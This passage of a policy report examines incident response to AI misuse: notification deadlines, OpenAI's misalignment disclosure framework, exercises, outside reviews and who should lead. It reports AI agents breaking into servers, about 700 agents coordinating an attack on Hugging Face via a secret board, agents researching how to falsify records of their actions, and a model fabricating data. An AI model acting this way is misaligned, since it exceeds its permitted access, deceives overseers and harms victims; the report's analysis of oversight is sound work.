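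| Clock | Latest date for the first notice |
|---|---|
| CERT-In, 6 hours | August 12 or 13 |
| NIS2 early warning, 24 hours | August 13 |
| CIRCIA or RAISE Act, 72 hours | August 15 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | August 17 |
| SB 53, standard deadline, 15 days | August 27 |
| What OpenAI did | September 10 |

Even the longest of these deadlines would have brought the news two weeks earlier, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days.

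### DigiNotar

OpenAI at least told the victim itself, whereas DigiNotar, a Dutch company, tried to deal with a much more dangerous breach in private. DigiNotar issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine, and the Dutch government relied on the company for many of its sites. In the summer of 2011 a hacker broke in and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Anyone with the Google certificate who could intercept a person's internet traffic could pose as Google and read that person's email.

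DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19. It revoked the false certificates it could find but missed the Google certificate. It hired a security firm to investigate, and told neither the Dutch authorities nor the browser makers. Fox-IT, a security company that later examined the case, found that use of the Google certificate rose quickly from August 4 and came from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran. In late August an Iranian Gmail user posted on a Google help forum about a strange warning in his browser. Germany's government CERT alerted its Dutch counterpart on August 29, 41 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in.

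The Dutch government soon stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates and took over its operations, and the company went bankrupt that September. The EU later required such companies to report a breach within 24 hours.

Much of the damage happened while DigiNotar believed it had the breach under control. If it had reported in July, browser makers could have stopped trusting all of its certificates without waiting for a complete list of the false ones. Some Iranian users might still have been exposed for a few days, but probably not for most of August. This is a strong reason to count the reporting deadline from discovery, even when a company thinks it has contained the problem. An AI developer that has banned an attacker's known accounts is in a similar position. It may have missed another account, a stolen password or a second route into the network that other companies or the victims could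 spot.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On September 16, 2026, six days after the email to Services Australia and eight days before Albanese made the breach public, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, give the targets:

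| Track | Target for telling the public |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer, with no stated number of days |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but it may delay details for security or legal reasons. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues disagree.

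The framework improves on what existed before. In an earlier comparison of the companies, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The new framework also made six cases public at once. In one, a model searched public code for other people's leaked API keys and made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures.

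However, OpenAI decides what counts as misalignment, which track a case belongs on and whether a delay is justified. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the process is a step in the right direction but "remains internal and voluntary" (ABC News, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company had acted voluntarily because the industry has no common disclosure standard. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

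The Medicare case, which was not among the six, shows how much discretion this leaves. If the framework had existed in August, the case would probably have gone onto the slowest track, because it involved a third party and a complicated investigation. The incidents that matter most to outsiders therefore have no deadline. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only on September 15, which was a good reason not to publish the details on September 16, but that reason didn't apply to telling the agency privately in August.

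A public report and a warning to a victim need separate deadlines. Six business days is quick for a public account of odd behavior in training, but far too slow for warning the owner of a server that an agent has just entered. OpenAI could promise to contact any identified victim within 24 hours of finding an intrusion, on every track. It could also let an outside auditor review every case employees flag and publish how many the company decided not to disclose. An appeal to senior leadership helps an employee who disagrees with a manager, but it does little if the leaders themselves would rather not disclose the case.

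The framework does not cover misuse by customers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on such cases every few months, which are useful for researchers but come much too late to help the people under attack.

### Whether short deadlines produce bad reports

Companies often object that a short deadline forces them to report before they know what happened. In May 2022 eleven industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told CERT-In that six hours was too little and asked for 72. They argued that the people who have to write the report are also the ones trying to stop the attack. Early reports are also more likely to be wrong, and an agency that receives too many of them may miss the serious ones.

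The first account of almost any incident contains mistakes, but an early warning can still help. Microsoft's first warning to the US Commerce Department in 2023 gave the wrong date for the email theft, yet it allowed the department to start collecting evidence.

Staged reporting deals with most of the problem by requiring at each stage only what a company can reasonably know. The early warning under NIS2 need include little more than the fact that a significant incident has happened, whether the organization suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and whether other countries may be affected. The 72-hour notice adds a first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical traces of the attack. The cause isn't due until the final report. CERT-In's guidance similarly lets companies send whatever they have within six hours and the rest later. The US government's one-hour rule for its own agencies,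 stricter than any of the six deadlines, works the same way.

The objection also holds only if waiting makes a report reliable. OpenAI took 29 days to report and still left out the credentials. This is a single case, and a notice on August 13 might have contained more errors, but it would have let the agency ask questions four weeks earlier and perhaps find the missing fact itself.

Duplication is a more serious complaint. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 reporting requirements in effect across the US federal government. If a company has to report to five authorities at three stages, and each authority has its own form that takes two hours, the company spends 30 hours on paperwork. If it could instead send one common form at each stage to a single office, which passed it to the others, it would spend six. Duplication is therefore a reason to create a single place to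 report rather than to extend the deadline.

Companies may also delay reporting because they fear punishment. NIS2 states that notifying does not by itself increase an organization's liability, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Regulators could go further and announce that they will not penalize an honest mistake in an early warning if the company corrects it promptly. They should penalize companies that conceal incidents.

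The worry about volume is reasonable too, since sending an early warning for every banned account would produce far too many warnings. A better trigger is a risk to an identifiable person or organization outside the company. The developer would then report an intrusion into a hospital at once and leave a failed attempt to write malicious code for a quarterly summary.

None of the legal deadlines is short enough for live misuse. The three-hour cloud takeover would have ended before even India's deadline. Developers should treat the legal deadlines as outer limits and phone a victim as soon as an analyst thinks the attack is probably real, within an hour if possible. The written early warning to an authority can follow within 24 hours. The authority also needs that warning, particularly if governments take on the larger role in containment that some proposals give them.

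### What the first notice should contain

A first notice is useful if a stranger can read it at 3 a.m. and know what to do. An invented example from a developer to a hospital might read:

> An intruder is using our AI model inside your network. We saw commands on your server "records-2" between 1:10 and 1:55 a.m. your time today. We suspended the account at 2:05, but the intruder also has a working staff login and may still be inside. Please call us now and we will tell you which login to disable. We don't yet know whether patient data left the network. To check that this message is genuine, use the emergency number on our website and quote case 48213. We will write again by 4 a.m.

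The email takes less than a minute to read. It opens with the intrusion, gives times in the reader's time zone, and separates what the developer knows from what it doesn't. It asks for one specific action and promises another message. It leaves out the password in case the intruder is reading the hospital's mail, and includes a callback number so that the hospital is less likely to mistake the warning for spam, as some recipients of Microsoft's warnings did. Most of what the EU code asks for in a report, such as the chain of events and the root cause, can come later.

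OpenAI's email to Services Australia had some of these qualities. It described how the model had got in and what it had read and written, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it called the matter a "security vulnerability", although OpenAI's model had already exploited it. The agency's chief information security officer then told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and his staff spent the first working day checking whether it was valid. If the email had opened with "our model broke into your server on June 19", it would probably have reached senior people sooner.

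The wording and the address may both have come from OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which explains how the company reports flaws it finds in other organizations' software. Under the policy, OpenAI generally follows the recipient's own procedure, prefers security email addresses, and goes to CERTs only in certain circumstances. These rules suit a researcher reporting a bug, but if OpenAI's staff followed them in September, which is a guess, they used them to report a break-in by their own model.

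### A contact point that answers

Services Australia's Cyber Security Operation Centre works around the clock, so staff on duty could have read the email immediately. Analysts there continued the investigation through Monday night, but they evidently weren't monitoring the tip-off inbox. Automatically alerting the centre to each new message would have cost very little and could have saved most of the first 36 hours.

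A developer should never treat an unanswered email as a completed notification. It could phone first, send the details in writing, and ask for an acknowledgment within an hour. If none comes, it should call the national CERT, which is likely to know which official to call, even at night. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Guardian's reporting, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, twelve days after the email. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said that Altman did not mention the incident. Altman may not have known about it, but a company whose chief executive could meet the acting prime minister had better ways to report an incident than emailing a public inbox.

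India already requires organizations to name a point of contact for CERT-In. NIS2 requires the CSIRT or other authority to answer an early warning, within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organization asks, advice. The AI developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has a 24-hour communication protocol and named contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biology and cybersecurity. This is self-reported, so it is weak evidence that anyone would answer.

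The only way to find out whether a contact will respond is to test it. A developer could send a marked test message to each important contact every three months, at night or on a weekend, and record how long a person takes to reply. National CERTs could test developers the same way. Contact lists go out of date when people change jobs, and a wrong number does much less harm if it is discovered during a test than during an attack.

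## Exercises, reviews and keeping a team alive between crises

An exercise uses an invented incident to test whether all the people who would handle a real one can work together, whereas a test message shows only whether one contact answers. In a tabletop exercise, participants meet and talk through what they would do. In a functional exercise, they do much of it for real, emailing and phoning each other from their own desks in response to a fictional attack.

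### How an exercise works

Planners decide what they want to find out and write a scenario around it. They divide the scenario into "injects", pieces of news such as a customer's complaint or a journalist's question, which reach the players at set times. The players do their usual jobs, while a control team sends the injects and plays everyone who isn't taking part. Observers take notes. Immediately afterward, everyone meets for a "hotwash" to discuss what went wrong, and the organizers write up their findings.

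The largest American exercise of this kind is Cyber Storm, which CISA has held about every two years since 2006. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes the April 2024 exercise, in which more than 2,200 people from over 200 organizations took part for three days. A fictional group called the NS9 Snakes broke into cloud systems, mostly at food and farming companies, and a simulated social media platform showed how the public reacted.

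Most of the organizations had a response plan, but the exercise revealed problems that nobody could have found by reading the plan. Some players discovered that their main communication channel was down and that they had no backup on record. Others did not know whom to call, or depended on one experienced person who was absent. Most had never looked closely at their contracts with cloud providers, so they didn't know how long it would take to get back into a locked account.

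The government had trouble too. CISA and its partner agencies graded the attack "High" on the American severity scale, but the interagency group that advises on major incidents thought its size made it "Severe". Some agencies were too short of staff to contribute to the score, which suggests they might also struggle in a real emergency, when they would have no advance notice. Officials spent too long choosing Traffic Light Protocol labels for information that was often already public. Companies that reported an incident heard nothing back, which made them less inclined to report the next one.

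### Election exercises

In August 2018 the Department of Homeland Security held a three-day election exercise, Tabletop the Vote, with officials from 44 states and the District of Columbia. They worked through phishing emails, false stories on social media, and attacks on voter registration systems. Deciding who should call whom was also useful, because the department had taken until September 2017 to tell 21 states that Russian hackers had targeted them before the 2016 election.

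An exercise can also prepare people for the wrong event. In September 2020 the Aspen Institute, a Washington think tank, had journalists and social media staff rehearse their response to a leak of documents about Hunter Biden and a Ukrainian gas company. Yoel Roth of Twitter took part, according to documents that the journalist Michael Shellenberger published in 2022. The laptop story that appeared a few weeks later closely resembled the scenario. The exercise may have added to the suspicion that the FBI's warnings had already created. Planners can reduce this risk by varying the ending so that the alarming explanation sometimes turns out to be false.

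### Rehearsing AI incidents

CISA ran the first federal tabletop exercise on AI in June 2024 in Reston, Virginia, through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies that plans for cyber incidents. Over four hours, the players practiced sharing information about an attack on an AI-enabled system. A second exercise followed that September in San Francisco, with a scenario set in the financial industry. CISA used both to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook, which companies follow voluntarily, has checklists of what to tell CISA about an incident or a vulnerability and explains what CISA will do with the information.

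In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the first exercise, Lucas said the exercise was valuable and wanted more of them, but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve. He suggested asking which specific facts each party lacks. The playbook has a more basic gap for live misuse, because it is mainly about attacks on AI systems, whereas the spies who misused Claude needed the model to work properly. A developer that rehearsed only the playbook's cases would get little practice at handling this kind of misuse.

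More than 20 experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among AI security measures for cost-effectiveness, but not in the top ten for importance. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

A misuse drill could be quite small. In this invented example, the planners phone or message the staff on duty without warning:

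| Time | New information | What the planners watch for |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | A monitor flags an account that is scanning a hospital's network | How long it takes for a person to open the case |
| 2:25 | The customer writes that the hospital has hired it to test security | Whether anyone checks with the hospital, using a number the customer didn't supply |
| 2:40 | The executive who can suspend major customers doesn't answer | Whether a deputy has the authority and picks up |
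| 3:15 | A second account runs the same commands | Whether the staff connect the two cases |
| 4:00 | The hospital calls back. In half the drills it confirms the test, and in the other half it has never heard of the customer | How quickly the staff lift the suspension, or widen the response |

Four three-hour drills a year, with ten people in each, would take 120 person-hours. A 12-person team works about 20,000 hours a year (12 people × 32 hours × 52 weeks), so the drills would take the equivalent of 0.6% of its time.

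### Whether exercises improve the real response

Evidence that exercises speed up real responses is weak and comes mostly from the players' own opinions. About 5,000 people took part in Cyber Europe 2024, which simulated attacks on energy companies. ENISA, which organized the exercise, reports that 92% of players thought it had significantly improved their readiness. But the survey data cover only about two-thirds of the players, and ENISA found a gap between how prepared players felt and how prepared they were.

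Before the exercise, 60% of returning players felt prepared or extremely prepared for it, compared with 30% of newcomers. Practice may explain the difference, or better organizations may be more likely to return. The players were also rating their readiness for the exercise, not for an attack. For Cyber Storm, HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* offers testimonials, including one from a state official who thought the exercise had improved the agency's posture "tenfold".

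IBM found in 2022 that data breaches cost an average of $3.26 million at organizations with a response team and a regularly tested plan, and $5.92 million at those with neither. Some of that gap may come from other differences, since organizations that test their plans probably also patch their software and hire better staff. IBM also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells incident response services.

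When hackers broke into a US federal agency through a known flaw, CISA found that the agency's response plan was out of date and untested. Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* reports that the lack of clear procedures delayed outside help. An exercise would very likely have exposed these problems, but this is a single case, and a careful reading of the plan might have exposed them too.

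The argument for exercises therefore depends mostly on the real faults they find, although nobody has measured the benefit of finding them. Cyber Europe showed that Europe had no procedure for activating emergency measures when a gas incident crossed a border. Somebody then has to fix the fault, and ENISA can usually only advise. It suggests replaying part of a scenario to see whether a fix works. The next edition, in June 2026, covered railways and shipping, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026), so it could reveal little about whether the gas problem remained. Within a month of an exercise, an AI developer should repeat the part that failed and compare how long it took each time.

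### The Cyber Safety Review Board

After a real incident, an after-action review looks for the same kinds of fault. A company reviewing itself has the best access to the facts, but also the strongest reasons to go easy on itself. The United States tried using an outside board to review major cyber incidents. President Joe Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board to be set up in May 2021, and it started work in early 2022 with up to 20 members from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency and from technology and security companies.

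The Cyber Safety Review Board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. But the NTSB has full-time investigators and can compel companies to hand over evidence, while the cyber board's members had other jobs and relied on cooperation. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it subpoena power, but Congress did not act. Members from industry could also have conflicts of interest. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft, so Dmitri Alperovitch took her place for the review of the 2023 Microsoft email theft.

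That review took almost eight months, from August 2023 to April 2024, and drew on 20 organizations and experts. It is good evidence for outside review because the board got Microsoft to correct a public error. In September 2023, Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got its signing key. It admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board also blamed Microsoft's security culture, which a company is unlikely to do in its own report. In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

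On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, citing the misuse of resources. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies, and the dismissed members could not finish. The department could remove them by memo because the board had not been created by an act of Congress.

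### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

AI has no such board, so OpenAI chose its own outside reviewers after its agents broke into Hugging Face. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They published a 91-page report on August 26, 2026, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

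Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclose the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

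The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the dates, and nearly everything the investigators read was from July 7 to 13. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the report to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. In return, the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

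| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they got evidence | Could demand it by law | Asked for it | Received what OpenAI agreed to provide |
| Who controlled publication | The NTSB | The federal government | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Usual or actual time to a full report | One to two years | About eight months for Microsoft | Four weeks |

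The investigators worked much faster than the board, and they got better evidence by persisting. On the first visit they had about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts, they pointed out gaps in the records. By the third visit OpenAI had given them about 1,300, and they confirmed that these covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

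The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used a secret message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously imagined that only one or two agents were involved. The investigators also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'.

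The outside investigators could not examine the employees' reasoning, which matters most for incident response. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes, as well as the earlier incidents during training. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's account of why the warnings in May and June did not stop the tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were engaged to validate key findings. Their check is useful, but it is not equivalent to a public report by someone who can interview the on-call engineers.

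Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also had to rely on an OpenAI model to read most of the material, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to voluntarily grant NTSB-level access and editorial independence or, failing that, a law requiring them to do so for incidents above a set severity. Such a law would help most with companies that would never have invited METR. In the meantime, a developer could sign a contract with a reviewer before anything goes wrong. The reviewer would choose the dates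 and could interview the staff who handled the warnings. The developer could remove only defined secrets, such as passwords or customers' names, and the report would mark each removal. Both sides would find these terms easier to accept before they know who made the mistake.

### How response teams disappear

A review is of little use if the people who should act on it have left. Response teams are most vulnerable after a crisis, when the cost is still there but the danger seems to have passed. Four cases show how this happens:

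| Team | What it lost | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's civic integrity team | The company broke it up in December 2020; its core election staff fell from more than 300 to about 60 by 2022 | To apply its work more widely within a larger central team |
| Twitter | About half of some 7,500 employees in November 2022; 80% of its trust and safety engineers by May 2023 | Losses of more than $4 million a day |
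| CISA | Nearly 1,000 employees since January 2025, about a third of its staff | A smaller but more skilled workforce |
| The sharing centers for elections and for state and local governments | About $10 million a year from early 2025, then the remaining federal agreement that September | To remove duplication and focus on CISA's main mission |

Frances Haugen, who worked on Facebook's team and later leaked internal documents, said managers seemed to think the company no longer needed the team because the election had passed without riots. Guy Rosen denied that Facebook had disbanded the team and said the company had integrated it. The riot at the Capitol came about a month after the reorganization. Facebook also lifted its emergency restrictions in those weeks, so it's impossible to tell how much the reorganization mattered.

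Twitter provides the clearest evidence of harm, because Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required the company to supply figures. The number of trust and safety engineers fell from 279 to 55. Responses to users' reports of hateful content became 20% slower for tweets and 75% slower for direct messages. Twitter changed many other things at the time, so this before-and-after comparison can't prove that the cuts caused the slowdown, but one would expect cuts that large to slow responses.

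The effect of staffing cuts at CISA is still hard to measure. Madhu Gottumukkala, then the agency's acting director, told Congress in January 2026 that "we have the staff that we need", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Hoodline's *Trump Takes Ax to Election Cyber Cops as Washington Sweats 2026 Midterms* (2026) cites a New York Times finding that some state officials had become hesitant to ask Washington for help, even after confirmed incidents. If this is widespread, CISA will learn of fewer attacks and may appear to need fewer people. In August, Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate the effects of the cuts, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), they argued that CISA lost staff as attacks on critical infrastructure were accelerating.

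CISA's election work shrank more than the agency as a whole. The agency eliminated its election security advisers and stopped funding the information-sharing center for election offices, as House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained in a June letter. The broader center for state and local governments began charging membership fees after its federal agreement ended. A large state can pay, but a small county with one technician may drop out, even though attackers have no reason to avoid it.

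### What protects a team

In *Enabling the Sustainability and Success of a National Computer Security Incident Response*, Bills, Manley and Lord drew on the experience of national CERTs to identify what keeps such a team going. A team needs a parent organization that champions its mission and funding, enough authority to engage its constituency, and services that the constituency values. Bills and colleagues also recommend a staff member whose job is to keep leaders informed, because senior officials change often and may not know what the team does.

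A legal mandate helps protect a team, but only partly. Congress established CISA by law in 2018, and the agency still lost a third of its staff. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reported that it was still rebuilding in June 2026. The law did keep the agency in existence, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no law of its own, lost all its members in a day. A mandate would protect more if it specified a capacity, such as answering urgent reports within an hour at any time of day, because an agency or developer that cut its night shift would then visibly break the rule.

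A response team's funding needs similar protection. The administration proposed ending CISA's election security program, but Congress gave the agency $39.61 million to continue it in fiscal year 2026, including an adviser in each region. That money can't bring back experienced people who have taken other jobs. The election sharing center was worse off because it depended heavily on a single funder. A developer could fund its response team for two or three years at a time and keep that money separate from the budget of the product teams whose customers the response team may have to suspend.

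A record of cases shows a response team's value in a quiet year. After a calm election, Facebook's team had little other evidence of its work, and managers could take the calm as proof that the danger was over. A response team should record the attacks it interrupted, how long each took and what it missed, and report the figures to the board every few months. Duties that continue between crises, such as slow investigations, drills and helping victims, supply those cases and keep skills current.

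Companies should also be careful about cutting a team that works in shifts. Filling one seat around the clock takes 5.25 people, so if a 12-person team covering two seats loses four members, the remaining eight can fill only about one and a half seats. One person would then be working alone for roughly half of all hours, and managers would probably leave the gap at night, when fewer people notice it.

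## Who should lead the response to AI misuse

When a criminal uses an AI model against several hospitals, the developer, the hospitals and usually a government agency all respond. Someone has to keep a single list of victims, decide who contacts each one and settle disagreements about what to do next. Otherwise two teams may give one hospital conflicting advice while nobody calls the others. The main candidates for this job are the developer, a national CERT and a government body that specializes in AI.

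### The developer

The Frontier Model Forum describes a response led by the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams. They may bring in outside lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors, and in serious cases they coordinate with government agencies. The best argument for this arrangement is speed, because the developer often sees the attack first, knows how its model works and can close an account without asking anyone. The Forum also advises institutions to build on the staff and procedures they already have for other incidents, which is quicker than creating a new organization.

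A developer is less suited to the work that follows. It doesn't know the hospital's night staff and can't order a competitor to do anything. It may also want to understand an embarrassing incident fully before telling anyone, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

US guidance currently leaves most of the work to developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and test advanced agents, from limiting an agent's network access to notifying the government. It covers only "uninstructed" actions, such as an agent breaking into a hospital on its own initiative. That excludes agents that follow a criminal's orders and even those that an attacker hijacks with hidden instructions, which count as instructed. Much of the advice would still help with misuse, including the drills, the severity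 scores and a channel for reports from outsiders.

### An existing cyber team

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home of the first CERT, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. Its broad mission is to analyze and respond to threats and incidents that arise from advances in AI (Carnegie Mellon University, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*).

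Part of its current work is the narrower job of handling reports of AI flaws and incidents. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report an AI flaw or incident to developers, government agencies or the institute. AISIRT and the original CERT review the reports that reach the institute and, if necessary, arrange for all the affected companies to be told. This is useful because people often report a flaw to only one company when dozens of products may share it.

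CERTs also have contacts and habits that a new body would need years to build. NIST slides argue that the US government should add AI incidents to existing response doctrine, and mention equipping response teams with "fly-away kits" for AI. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes a similar case for using the information-sharing centers that industries already have. Hospitals have Health-ISAC, which mentions its threat alerts and daily reports in *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*. A hospital is more likely to believe a 3 a.m. warning from an organization it already knows than from a new one.

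Coordinating the repair of a flaw usually takes days or weeks. Stopping a criminal with a paid account means closing the account rather than repairing a flaw, and neither AISIRT nor a national CERT can close it.

The US plan for an AI information-sharing center, the AI-ISAC, has moved slowly. The AI Action Plan assigned it to Homeland Security, a Commerce Department center for AI standards and the White House's cyber director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August 2026 report that urged the government to make AI such a sector, with CISA as its lead agency. The designation would give AI companies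 access to more federal services.

The White House has since focused on a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and has left CISA out of its public discussions. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. That is a particular problem for attacks on hospitals, where someone has to know whom to call. But CISA would need to rebuild its staff before it could lead.

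### A specialist government body

The most detailed proposal for a specialist body comes from Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) would require each developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose a risk to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, a developer that had claimed its model couldn't help an amateur attack the power grid would have to report a customer who was getting such help, even if no outage followed.

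The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most, through a phone line or mailbox staffed at all hours. The agency could then coordinate containment, and later investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to fix the same weakness.

Ortega argues for these powers by comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. American nuclear plants must report an incident within one to 24 hours, depending on its severity. On September 11, 2001, aviation authorities shut down US airspace within about an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. No airline could have done that, just as no AI developer has authority over a power company or a rival developer.

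In Ortega's invented example, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to write convincing fake emails to power grid employees. The developer blocks the attacker and phones the agency six hours after the discovery. The agency warns the grid operator and passes the attacker's details to the police.

The proposal does not address how the rules would apply to open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) or whether the agency would have the skills to investigate. It also gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible, since each claim creates something to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review the cases before release and insist on some broad claims. The proposal also covers only the most extreme threats to national security, so a gang that extorts money from one hospital might not be covered.

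The Super Intelligence Force could become such a body, but so far its plans mostly concern receiving reports. Its charter, adopted on October 15, 2026, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. In November they also discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

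Europe's specialist AI bodies have the expertise to lead a rapid response, but that isn't their job. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and researches safeguards, often with developers' cooperation, but it has no legal power over developers. The NCSC, not the Institute, handles serious cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models and receives their reports of serious incidents. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, but the formal procedure would probably take longer than one night.

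### China's emergency system

China has added AI to a system it already uses for disasters. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area to monitor, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

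1. Prevention and preparedness
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

Guidelines from September 2025 apply these phases to companies that offer generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automated monitoring of user prompts and model outputs.

This system's main advantage is that it assigns responsibilities in advance and can mobilize resources quickly. But Zhang and colleagues describe rules and proposals without measuring how quickly the system responds to a real attack, so their work does not show whether it would act within hours. They also note that China's current AI rules deal mainly with content and security, not catastrophes. A government that treats forbidden political speech as a security incident could use the emergency channel to suppress it.

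The system faced a small test in early 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's national CERT warned that the agent might misinterpret a user's instructions and delete emails or other important data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, but they couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

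### Where elections and cyber defense are poor guides

Whoever leads the response, the developer of an open-weight model has no account to suspend once someone runs a copy on their own computer. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones and warn that users can easily remove most safeguards.

A company that rents out an open-weight model on its own servers can still close a customer's account, and Ortega suggests that such hosts might be responsible for reporting incidents. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, which Bengio and colleagues consider the hardest safeguard to remove. Society also has to prepare for misuse it can't prevent, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If an attacker runs a private copy, no developer can lead the response, so the victim and a CERT have to lead it.

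Even with a hosted model, outsiders depend far more on the developer than they did on Facebook, where most of the posts in question were public. The developer usually has the record of the conversation and the ability to end it, although a cloud company that resells the model may have part of the record and some of the control. A CERT can't see whether the developer has closed every account involved. Investigators with legal access could check afterward, but during the incident everyone has to trust the developer. The victim's logs help somewhat, as they did at Hugging Face.

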